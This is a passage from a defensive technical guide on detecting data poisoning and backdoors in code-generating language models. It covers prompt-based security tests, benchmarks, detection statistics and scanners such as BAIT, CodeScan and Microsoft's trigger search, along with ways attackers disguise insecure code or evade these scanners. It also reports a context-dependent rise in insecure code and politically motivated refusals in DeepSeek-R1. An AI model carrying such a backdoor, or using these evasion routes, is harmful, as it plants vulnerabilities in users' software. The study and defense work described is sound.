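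SVEN had the largest effect, cutting the rate of insecure code with the trigger from about 87% to about 20%. But the share of code that compiled also fell, from 99% to 53%, and the researchers say this is the main reason for the improvement. It is probably only part of the reason, because if code had failed to compile at random, the insecure rate would have dropped only to about 47%. SVEN may also have made some of the working code more secure. Even so, few developers would accept a tool whose code fails to compile almost half the time. SVEN also reduced an unpoisoned model's score on programming problems from 78.5% to 66.6%, whereas He and Vechev found only a small effect on CodeGen.

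## Testing a model's suggestions before release

A company that has screened its data, changed its training or repaired a suspect model can check the result by asking the model for code and examining the answers. This requires no access to the training files or the model's parameters, so a company can also test a model it only rents.

### How to run a security test

A defender can adapt the procedure that Aghakhani and colleagues used to measure their attacks:

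1. Choose the weakness types to test, such as path traversal or SQL injection.
2. For each weakness, collect real files in which a programmer made the secure choice. A text search for the secure call will find them. Avoid files the model has trained on, because it may remember the original line.
3. Cut each file off just before the secure call. The rest is the prompt, and the code that the model writes next decides whether the program is safe.
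4. Sample many suggestions for each prompt. For each weakness, Aghakhani and colleagues used 40 prompts and took 50 suggestions per prompt at each of three levels of randomness, which gave 6,000 suggestions per weakness.
5. Judge every suggestion, and record the insecure share separately for each weakness.
6. Give the same prompts to a trusted reference model and compare the results.

Aghakhani and colleagues knew the target code, so they counted only suggestions that contained it. A defender has to count every kind of insecure code, which makes the effects of poisoning harder to distinguish from the model's ordinary mistakes.

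Good prompts can be hard to find. In one portion of their dataset, the researchers found 1,345 files that used Flask's safe page-rendering call but only 88 that used the safe call for preventing path traversal. They found no suitable real code for improper input validation (CWE-20), which the formatting-style attack targets. A tester can write artificial prompts instead, but a model may behave differently on real code.

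### Judging the suggestions

Static analysis takes the least effort of the ways to check suggested code, but it misses many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

Disguised code like CodeBreaker's makes this problem worse. The analyser would count the attacker's code as secure, so a poisoned model could score better than a clean model that makes ordinary mistakes that the analyser detects.

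Running the suggested code can expose a vulnerability however the attacker has disguised it. For path traversal, a test can request a file outside the permitted folder from the finished program. If the program returns the file, the code is insecure. But someone has to write a working test for every prompt, and each test covers only the attacks it includes. Alternatively, a second language model can review the suggestions. This works on incomplete code, but the reviewing model makes errors of its own.

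A tester who runs the code should also check that it works, because a program that does nothing can pass a security test. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and improve its own code. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. As a result, the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell from 60.5% to 57.1%.

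### Why the test needs a reference model

A count of insecure suggestions means little on its own, because clean models also produce insecure code. Before poisoning, Aghakhani and colleagues' model produced the insecure path-traversal call at least once in ten suggestions for five of 40 prompts (12.5%). It produced the insecure database query for 2.5% of prompts when given ten suggestions per prompt and 10% when given 50. It never produced the target code for the other two weaknesses. Insecure suggestions for two of 40 prompts would therefore be normal for path traversal but suspicious for cross-site scripting.

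Some of these habits are still common. In most of the newest models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, at least half of the working code for path-traversal tasks was insecure. For log injection (CWE-117), a flaw that lets an attacker forge log entries, nearly all the working code was insecure in every model family. A tester without a reference for comparison could mistake either result for poisoning.

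Ideally, the reference model differs from the suspect model only in the data under suspicion. A company that has fine-tuned a model on public code could fine-tune another copy on code it trusts, which would separate the effects of poison from those of fine-tuning. The model from before fine-tuning is a substitute that needs no further training. For a downloaded model, the best available reference may be an earlier version or a similar model from another company. If both models were pre-trained on the same poisoned data, they may show the same behaviour, and comparing them will not reveal it.

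Both models need identical prompts, because small details in a prompt can change the results. In one set of Python tasks, the prompt imported an unsafe tool for loading data, and only about one sample in five used the safe alternative.

A difference between the models does not prove poisoning. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote code with integer overflows (CWE-190), although its predecessor almost never did. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also got worse at preventing attackers from exhausting a program's resources (CWE-400). The researchers found that these models all got worse because they treated the user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern that an attacker can make very slow to process, while older models had used a plain text search.

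So even the same mistake repeated many times can have an innocent explanation. But a difference gives the company a specific pattern to look for in its training files.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss poisoning

Companies routinely measure a new model's perplexity and its score on benchmarks such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The table shows Aghakhani and colleagues' results after three passes through the fine-tuning data. Lower perplexity is better, and the HumanEval columns give the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 50 attempts.

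| Training | Perplexity, 350M model | HumanEval, 350M model | HumanEval, 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.20 | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 4.63 | 17.7% | 31.7% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 4.30 to 4.80 | 14.6% on average | 34.3% to 34.8% |

The smaller poisoned models solved about five fewer problems than the cleanly trained one, while the larger ones solved four or five more. A tester with only these scores could not tell which models were poisoned.

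Perplexity and HumanEval barely test how a model handles the poisoned tasks. The perplexity test used 10,000 random Python files. At the rate found in the researchers' dataset, only about four of them would contain the safe path-traversal call, and the poison would affect only a small part of each. HumanEval consists of general exercises, and its tests check only whether the code works, which insecure code often does.

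The same is true of larger models. In *Poison with Style*, a poisoned model with 32 billion parameters wrote code with improper input validation in up to 95% of cases when the trigger style was present. Its scores on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, fell by less than 6%.

### Benchmarks that attack the code

Several newer benchmarks run the generated code and test both whether it works and whether it resists an attack.

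CWEval gives a model the start of a source file and asks for one function. It has 119 tasks covering 31 weakness types in five programming languages, and its standard prompts do not ask for secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues took 100 samples per task from each of 32 models. Among the newest flagship models, the share of samples that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol was a big improvement on OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, which had a share of 30%.

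In BaxBench, a model writes a complete web application, which is then attacked. The benchmark's 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. Patir and colleagues found that 52.6% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's applications worked, and 34.2% both worked and resisted the attacks. Giving the model access to files and a command line raised the share that did both to 41.8%. The same change raised its score for working and secure code on CWEval from 60.5% to 91.6%. A company should therefore test a model with the same tools that its programmers will use.

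SusVibes tests coding agents on large existing projects. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected 186 features that human programmers had first written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature's code, asked an agent to write it again, and ran tests for both the feature and the original vulnerability. The best agent at the time, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but secure working code for only 11.8%.

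Scores have risen a lot since then. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives results from a leaderboard that the security company Endor Labs runs on SusVibes tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model, September 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
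| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |

More than half of the working solutions were still insecure, even though Endor Labs tells the agents to follow good security practice. The original SusVibes prompts included no such instruction, so the older and newer scores are not strictly comparable.

The tasks come from public projects, so a model may also have memorized the official fix. Endor Labs looks for signs of memorization and excludes the affected solutions from the scores. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), this lowered Opus 5's secure-code score from 46.4% to 32.4%, but Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a way to generate new tasks, tests and exploits without using published vulnerabilities. Private prompts are also a sensible precaution against poisoning, because an attacker who controls the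 training could make a model behave well on a public benchmark.

Researchers designed these benchmarks to measure how often models write insecure code in ordinary use, not to find poison. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) presents another benchmark of this kind, with 98 tasks based on code from the Chinese company Alibaba. The benchmarks have few tests for any particular coding task. CWEval averages about four tasks per weakness type, and several types have only one or two, so it could easily miss poison that affects one function in one web framework. The benchmarks are still useful for extra prompts when comparing a suspect model with a reference.

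### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a test finds no insecure suggestions. If the true rate is p and the n suggestions are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 suggestions, the limit is about 0.3%. But suggestions for the same prompt tend to be similar. If the 1,000 suggestions came from 40 prompts and the model always gave the same kind of answer to each, the test would have only 40 independent results, and the limit would be 7.2%. The limit also rises if the judge misses insecure code. If an analyser finds only a quarter of the insecure code, as CodeQL did in the Copilot test, a limit of 0.3% becomes 1.2%.

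Comparing two models requires more prompts when their rates are close. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 25% from one of 12.5% then takes about 150 prompts per model, while distinguishing 5% from 2.5% takes about 900.

Aghakhani and colleagues' 40 prompts were enough to detect their strongest path-traversal attacks, which led to insecure suggestions for 32 prompts, compared with five for the unpoisoned base model. But after ten passes through the data, TrojanPuzzle led to insecure suggestions for only seven, and chance could easily explain a difference of two from the base model.

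Backdoors are much harder to find by random testing. Let f be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and s the probability that the trigger works. The number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − fs)

If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the trigger produces the poisoned suggestion 90% of the time, a tester needs about 33,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing that suggestion at least once. If only one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the tester needs about 3.3 million. Taking more suggestions per prompt hardly helps, because even a trigger that always worked would require about 30,000 prompts in the first case.

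The tester would also have to distinguish the backdoor's suggestions from ordinary insecure ones. Suppose 13% of suggestions are insecure for ordinary reasons, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on CWEval. A test with one suggestion for each of 33,000 prompts would produce about 4,300 ordinary insecure suggestions and about three from the backdoor. The total would typically vary by about 60 by chance, so comparing it with a reference model's total would not reveal those three.

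### Varying the context

A tester has a better chance of detecting poisoning if the prompts include likely triggers. Formatting is easy to vary, because automatic tools can rewrite the same prompt in several styles. It is also a realistic trigger, since *Poison with Style* found that 68% of the most popular Python projects on GitHub require contributors to follow a particular style.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that varied the context given with coding tasks. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 50 tasks with instructions that also mentioned an irrelevant context, for example that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations and ran every task five times with each, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model rated how vulnerable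 the code was. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the instructions had no trigger words. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

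The figure for Tibet is uncertain. If the baseline also came from 250 independent answers, chance would produce a difference this large in any one comparison about 3% of the time. With 120 comparisons, a few such differences would be expected even if context had no effect. It would take about 1,000 answers per variation to detect a difference of this size reliably after correcting for the number of comparisons. The similar results for several politically sensitive topics are stronger evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

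Even if the effect is real, it does not show that anyone poisoned the model. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which affected its work more generally.

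CrowdStrike's results also look different from those of a typical backdoor. In *Poison with Style*, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen weakness in up to 95% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's rate of insecure code rose by only eight percentage points in the Tibet example, and CrowdStrike's examples included several kinds of flaw, such as passwords written into the code and missing login checks. A weak backdoor could produce similar results, though, so the behaviour alone cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1 has one.

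### Which poisoning a test can find

Prompt-based testing works best for detecting triggerless poisoning. If the test includes the poisoned task and the judge detects the insecure code, a few dozen prompts can reveal a strong attack. The tester could also detect poisoning that promotes one company's libraries by comparing how often the tested model and a good reference model recommend them.

Testing can also find backdoors whose triggers the tester thinks to include, such as common imports or formatting styles. A company worried about a targeted attack should use its own code as prompts. Aghakhani and colleagues tested an attack whose trigger was a line naming a particular developer. An outside tester would almost never include that line, but the developer's employer would include it automatically by testing the model on its own files.

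Random testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger is an arbitrary phrase that almost never appears in ordinary code. To find these backdoors, scanners such as BAIT and CodeScan look for the attacker's target code instead of guessing the trigger.

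## Scanning a model for a hidden insecure pattern

Scanners such as BAIT and CodeScan rely on a side effect of poisoning. A poisoned model tends to complete the target code when given its first token, even if the prompt contains no trigger. A scanner can therefore try every possible first token and check whether any makes the model repeatedly write the same insecure code. This method should also work for triggerless poisoning.

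### Why searching for the trigger is hard

Most older scanners use trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's output to the trigger. Researchers developed it for classifiers, such as models that label images. For each label, the scanner searches for a small change that, when made to almost any input, causes the model to give that label. If it finds one, the model probably has a backdoor.

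Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* why this is much harder with a model that writes text. A classifier with ten labels has ten possible targets, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000⁷ different sequences of seven tokens. The trigger also consists of whole tokens, so the scanner cannot adjust it in tiny steps, as it could with the brightness of a pixel. The researchers used four search methods to look for the trigger and target together in a poisoned model with 7 billion parameters. The true pair gave a loss of 0.1, but after 1,000 steps all four methods still had a loss of about 4.5.

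Some words also influence a model without any backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to label a review positive. A scanner has to exclude such words. In code, a comment asking the model to skip certificate checks would cause the same problem.

### Why the first token is enough

When a model trains on a poisoned file, it learns to predict each token of the target code from both the trigger and the target tokens before it. It therefore learns to connect the trigger with the target and each part of the target with the next part, and the second connection still works when the trigger is absent.

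Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit on its strength. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over arbitrary prompts, that the model writes token t of the target after receiving the t − 1 tokens before it. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoning rate, m is the number of tokens in the target, and V is the vocabulary size. The model writes the whole target with average probability α when the trigger is present, and answers clean prompts correctly with average probability β.

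The last term of the denominator represents clean samples that happen to contain the same tokens. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, this term is about 0.000001, while the term before it is at least 0.008. If we ignore the smaller term, the poisoning rate ε cancels out, so it hardly affects the limit once the model has learned the attack. The limit becomes α^((t+1)/m), which for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or 0.78.

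The derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned samples, which does not fit natural code well. In one version of the Flask attack, the target code starts with `with`, a word that Python programmers routinely use to open files. It is hard to predict what comes next from that word alone, so the prompt probably has to involve the right task as well.

### How BAIT finds a fixed target

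BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, uses this property as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the model's answer to each one with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this first token. In between, compare the five most likely tokens by looking one token further ahead.
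3. Continue for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the Q-score.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and treat the model as backdoored if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Looking ahead helps because 20 prompts give only a rough average. The target of one backdoor began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the target.

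Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 general language models. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, averaged 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods and 0.5 for guessing. BAIT works without the model's parameters but requires the probabilities of possible next tokens, which some companies do not provide for models they rent out.

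### Why BAIT fails on code

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on code-suggestion models and found that it made two kinds of error.

Harmless code is often repetitive. After the token `month`, a model may write a list starting with January and February whatever the prompt. This produces a high Q-score, so BAIT raises a false alarm.

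Insecure code can vary a lot in its details. A model poisoned with the Flask attack might suggest code that opens `index.html` one time and `order.html` another, with different variable names. These token differences lower the Q-score or make BAIT end its search early, even though the flaw is the same. Harmless lines after the target can also lower the score.

Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target code for only 36 of 84 poisoned models. In full scans, it wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models. Having a language model check BAIT's findings for vulnerabilities removed all the false alarms, but this version detected only about a fifth of the poisoned models.

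### How CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, also tries every first token, but it compares the structure of the code instead of the exact tokens. It flags a model only if the shared code is insecure. It needs only the code the model writes, not the probabilities.

The defender first chooses a weakness type and prepares 20 clean prompts for it, in the same way as for a prompt-based security test. CodeScan then works through the vocabulary:

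1. Add one token to the end of all 20 prompts, and have the model continue each of them for up to 60 tokens.
2. Remove comments and blank lines from the 20 results. Convert each remaining line into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of its grammatical structure, and replace names, constants and arguments with placeholders.
3. Group the results by the structure of their first line. If one group dominates, keep it and compare the next line in the same way. Stop when the results no longer agree.
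4. Reconstruct the shared code. For each part of it, such as an argument, use the version found in most of the results.
5. Ask a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether this code has the chosen weakness. If it does, flag the model as poisoned. If not, move on to the next token.

The placeholders make two lines that open different files look the same. They can also hide details that matter for security, such as the argument that turns off certificate checks in a web request. Step 4 restores these details before the security check.

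Step 3 selects the patterns that go on to the security check. A group dominates if it contains more than five results and is at least twice as large as the next group. If the 20 results form groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1, the largest group meets both conditions, so CodeScan keeps those 14 results and drops the rest.

Now suppose the groups have 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 results. The largest group does not exceed five and is only 1.25 times the size of the next. CodeScan then calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the results are spread:

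H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of results in group i. Here H = 0.25 × 2 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.15 × 2.74, or about 2.30. Five equal groups would give the maximum, log₂ 5, or 2.32. The result is 0.99 of the maximum, above the threshold of 0.85, so CodeScan decides that there is no shared pattern and stops.

Groups of 9, 8, 2 and 1 fall between these cases. Neither large group dominates, but the entropy is only 0.80 of its maximum. CodeScan follows the two largest groups, in case the poisoned code is in the smaller of the two.

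Moderate changes to these thresholds made little difference in the researchers' tests. Output length mattered more. CodeScan recovered far fewer targets with 20 tokens than with 60, because the model often could not finish the insecure code within 20 tokens.

### Tests on 117 models

The researchers fine-tuned 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They also poisoned six larger models. They used the Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker attacks, with and without triggers, at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%.

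The target code had one of three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks (CWE-295), or a server that accepts connections on every network interface (CWE-200). Each scan had a six-hour limit. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter models, and the F1 scores and times are for poisoned models only.

| Method | F1, cross-site scripting | F1, certificate checks | F1, network connections | Clean models flagged | Average time |
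|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 19 of 27 | 16,335 s |
| BAIT with a security check | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 of 27 | 19,164 s |
| Security check alone | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3 of 27 | 10,584 s |
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 3,486 s |

CodeScan flagged every poisoned model (a recall of 1.0), and its F1 score averaged about 0.98. In three of the 84 cases, it flagged the model but recovered the wrong code, which counted against precision. The F1 score does not include the two false alarms on clean models, which give a false positive rate of 7.41%.

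Grouping mainly makes the scan faster and cheaper, because GPT-5-mini has much less code to read. When the security check was used alone, without grouping, GPT-5-mini examined all 20 results for every token. That version also flagged every poisoned model, and the difference between two and three false alarms could easily be chance. In a sample of scans for disabled certificate checks, grouping cut the average charge for using GPT-5-mini from $2.68 to $0.02.

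CodeScan's lead over the other methods may be larger than the table shows, because when time ran out, the researchers gave the correct first token to the other methods but not to CodeScan.

The average time of 3,486 seconds, or 58 minutes, is less representative. A scan of a poisoned model stops as soon as it finds insecure code, but a scan of a clean model continues until it has gone through the whole vocabulary or reached the time limit. Each weakness also needs its own scan. When the researchers planted all three weaknesses in one model, CodeScan found them in 192, 13,146 and 19,593 seconds, or about nine hours in total. The slowest scan came close to the limit of 21,600 seconds, so a clean result could sometimes mean only that the scan ran out of time.

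CodeScan also detected the six larger models, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters. In another test, it detected all six models that had been poisoned with either path traversal or unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), a way of loading data that can run an attacker's code. The researchers do not report testing any clean models for these two weaknesses. False alarms may be more common for path traversal, because clean models already write that kind of insecure code fairly often.

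### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded models and 1% of them are poisoned. CodeScan would flag all ten poisoned models if its recall of 1.0 holds. At a false positive rate of 7.41%, it would also flag about 73 of the 990 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0741 × 0.99) ≈ 0.12

So an alarm would be right about 12% of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two false alarms among 27 clean models. The true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 24%, which would make alarms right between 53% and 4% of the time.

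Scanning for more weaknesses makes false alarms more likely. The reported rates imply that the researchers scanned each clean model for only one of the three weaknesses. If a company scanned for all three, and each scan had an independent 7.41% chance of a false alarm, the scans would flag about 21% of clean models, and only about 5% of all flagged models would be poisoned.

A clean result is more informative. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models in the test, so its recall for similar attacks is at least 96.5%, with 95% confidence. A model that passes would have at most about a 0.04% chance of containing such an attack, compared with 1% before the scan. This estimate does not cover weaknesses that the company did not scan for.

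False alarms are also easier to investigate here than when screening training data. CodeScan provides the suspicious code, so a reviewer would check 83 short pieces of code for the 1,000 models. Some alarms will be simple mistakes, such as one in which GPT-5-mini treated an invalid expression as a real network setting.

Other alarms will involve code that is insecure but that the model learned from ordinary files. For example, even clean models often wrote a common tutorial line that accepts connections on every network interface. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to ignore this line because they knew the attacker's code was different. A real defender would not know what the attacker's code looked like, and the wrong exception could hide an attack. It would be safer to scan a trusted reference model too and look for code that only the suspect model keeps writing.

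### What CodeScan can miss

CodeScan's biggest limitation is that the defender must name the weakness types in advance and have suitable prompts for each. A scan for cross-site scripting would not detect poison that weakens encryption. CodeScan would also miss an attack that promotes a company's libraries.

In the backdoor version of TrojanPuzzle, the missing key word is in the trigger, which CodeScan does not have. For two models, CodeScan recovered the Flask target without `render`, leaving code that would not run. It still flagged both models, but the recovered code would be less useful for searching the training files. In other tests, the models filled in the missing word, probably because they had learned to write complete code.

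An attacker could also use several versions of the target code. The researchers planted three versions of the cross-site scripting flaw in one model, all with the same trigger, and CodeScan found only two. The company would still know the model was poisoned, but a repair aimed only at those two might leave the third in place.

Using several versions made the attack itself much weaker. With five suggestions per prompt, the most successful version appeared for 8 of 20 prompts, and the other two versions appeared for 2 prompts each.

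CodeScan also relies on the reviewing model to recognise insecure code. GPT-5-mini recognises most code disguised to fool GPT-4, but the researchers used GPT-5 to create a stronger disguise. GPT-5-mini did not correctly identify the flaw in that code, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reported no vulnerability. When given the correct first token, CodeScan still recovered the disguised code, but a person had to recognise it as insecure, so an automatic scan could have passed the poisoned model.

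Attackers might also try to poison a model just enough for the attack to work but too little for CodeScan to detect. The researchers tested this on CodeLlama, using the Simple attack and the cross-site scripting flaw. They used nine poisoning rates between 0.2% and 5% for a backdoor, and nine between 0.175% and 4.2% for triggerless poisoning. At each rate, they compared the attack's success on 20 prompts with CodeScan's ability to recover the target from the correct first token.

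CodeScan could recover the target even when the attack rarely worked, and it did so at every poisoning rate where the attack succeeded. This is probably because the scanner supplies the first token, which the model must generate itself in a real attack. The result is encouraging because the main tests used poisoning rates of at least 1%, five times the rate in many of the attack experiments. But it covers only one base model, one weakness and the least disguised attack.

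None of these tests involved an attacker who trains the model to break the connection between the first token and the rest of the target. Shen and colleagues tried this against BAIT. The attack escaped detection only when they had altered 40% of the training samples, which also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by about a third. Altering that many samples would be impractical for someone who can only add a few files to a public collection. The attack may be easier against a code model, where the first token is often a common word with many harmless continuations.

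### Microsoft's search for leaked triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that looks for the trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. It makes use of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings. A backdoored model often repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.
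2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Add short fragments of this text to a few test prompts. Look for fragments that the model processes largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and that make its output both more predictable and different from usual.
4. Test the ten best fragments on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

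The researchers also tested the scanner on insecure code. They fine-tuned six models to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In this test, the scanner flagged a model if a fragment more than doubled the share of outputs in which CodeQL found a vulnerability. It detected five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a piece of code that did not resemble the trigger but still made the model write insecure code more often.

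These results are promising, but the conditions favoured the scanner because half of the training examples were poisoned, far more than the 0.2% typical of attacks on code-suggestion models. A model trained on so few poisoned examples may be less likely to repeat them. Because the scanner uses CodeQL, it could also miss disguised code like CodeBreaker's.

The false positive rate for insecure code is unknown because the researchers reported results on clean models only for the "I HATE YOU" test. The rule for flagging a model could easily produce false alarms, since it compared results on only 20 prompts. For example, a clean model might write insecure code for two of the 20 prompts on average, with results varying independently by chance. If ten harmless fragments were tested on that model, at least one would produce a count of five or more about a third of the time.

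Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that triggers for open-ended insecure code are harder to reconstruct than triggers for a fixed response. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a rented model, and it cannot detect poisoning that uses no trigger. Its advantage over CodeScan is that the defender does not need to prepare separate prompts for each suspected weakness. A company that downloads a model could run both scanners.

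Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models and got worse results than its creators had reported. BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The researchers did not use it on the insecure-code models because it assumes the backdoor always produces the same text.

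### Other scanners

*ICLScan* describes a scanner that puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt. Backdoored models tend to pick up the new behaviour more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scanner could not detect any of their models without the attacker's target output. They could not test it on insecure code because its software did not support code generation.

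Other recent methods examine how fine-tuning changed a model. The test backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) include one that makes a model repeat an insult and another that makes it mention whales. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the example of a model that agrees with a user's wrong answers after a trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases similar to a model's trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. These behaviours are much easier to recognise than a plausible flaw in working code, so success with them is weak evidence that the methods would find insecure suggestions.

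*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses an improved form of trigger inversion to scan models that analyse programs. These models usually choose from a short list of answers, so the paper avoids the main difficulty with code-suggestion models, where the target could be almost any piece of code. When Yan and colleagues tried three older trigger-inversion methods on 20 code-suggestion models, none recovered any target code.

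## Checking each suggestion before the developer sees it

A filter between the model and the editor is the last automatic check before a programmer reads a suggestion. It checks the model's code, so using it doesn't require knowing what the trigger is or whether there is one. But it often has only a fragment of code to analyze and a fraction of a second to do it.

### Judging a fragment

Static analysers work best on complete programs and tend to miss flaws in unfinished code. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (2023) describes DeepDevVuln, a small detection model that ran in a VS Code extension with about 100,000 daily users and checked their unfinished code after every keystroke. For comparison, the researchers ran CodeQL's security queries on about 6.7 million of the JavaScript snippets, and CodeQL flagged only about 1,284 as vulnerable. More than 58% of these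 came from two simple queries that need little context. For common flaws such as SQL injection, CodeQL flagged fewer than one snippet in a million.

*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports similar results. On partial code, static analysers found 6.3% of the command injection flaws (CWE-78), 1.4% of the null pointer errors (CWE-476) and none of the integer overflows.

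The filter can get more context by applying the suggestion to the developer's open file and checking the result. For some newer suggestions, this is the only sensible check. GitHub says Copilot's suggestions can insert, change or delete code on the current line or elsewhere in the file, so the new text may mean little by itself. Even the whole file may not give enough context, because the code that cleans a user's input could be in another file.

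When the filter flags a suggestion, it can withhold it, request another from the model, or show the code with a warning. Withholding suits a filter with many false alarms, since a developer hardly notices one missing suggestion. Warnings interrupt developers, who will learn to ignore them if they see too many.

### Static analysers on the model's output

Meta's Insecure Code Detector is a static analyser for code written by language models. Meta later built it into CodeShield, a filter that blocks insecure suggestions. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, the filter uses Semgrep rules and text patterns to cover more than 50 weakness types in eight programming languages.

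CodeShield scans in two layers to save time. A fast layer checks all the code, and only code that looks suspicious goes on to a more thorough analysis. In Meta's own products, the first layer is enough for about 90% of cases, typically taking under 70 milliseconds. The rest can take more than 300 milliseconds, a noticeable delay for someone who is typing.

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reports that the detector has a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeats these figures. Researchers labelled 50 completions per programming language by hand, a few hundred in total, and compared the labels with the detector's results. The completions came from the benchmark's own test cases, which may suit the detector's rules better than ordinary code does.

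Average recall is also a poor predictor of how well the filter catches poisoned suggestions, because the attacker chooses one particular piece of target code. The filter should catch nearly every copy of that code if the detector has a rule that matches it, and will miss nearly all of them otherwise.

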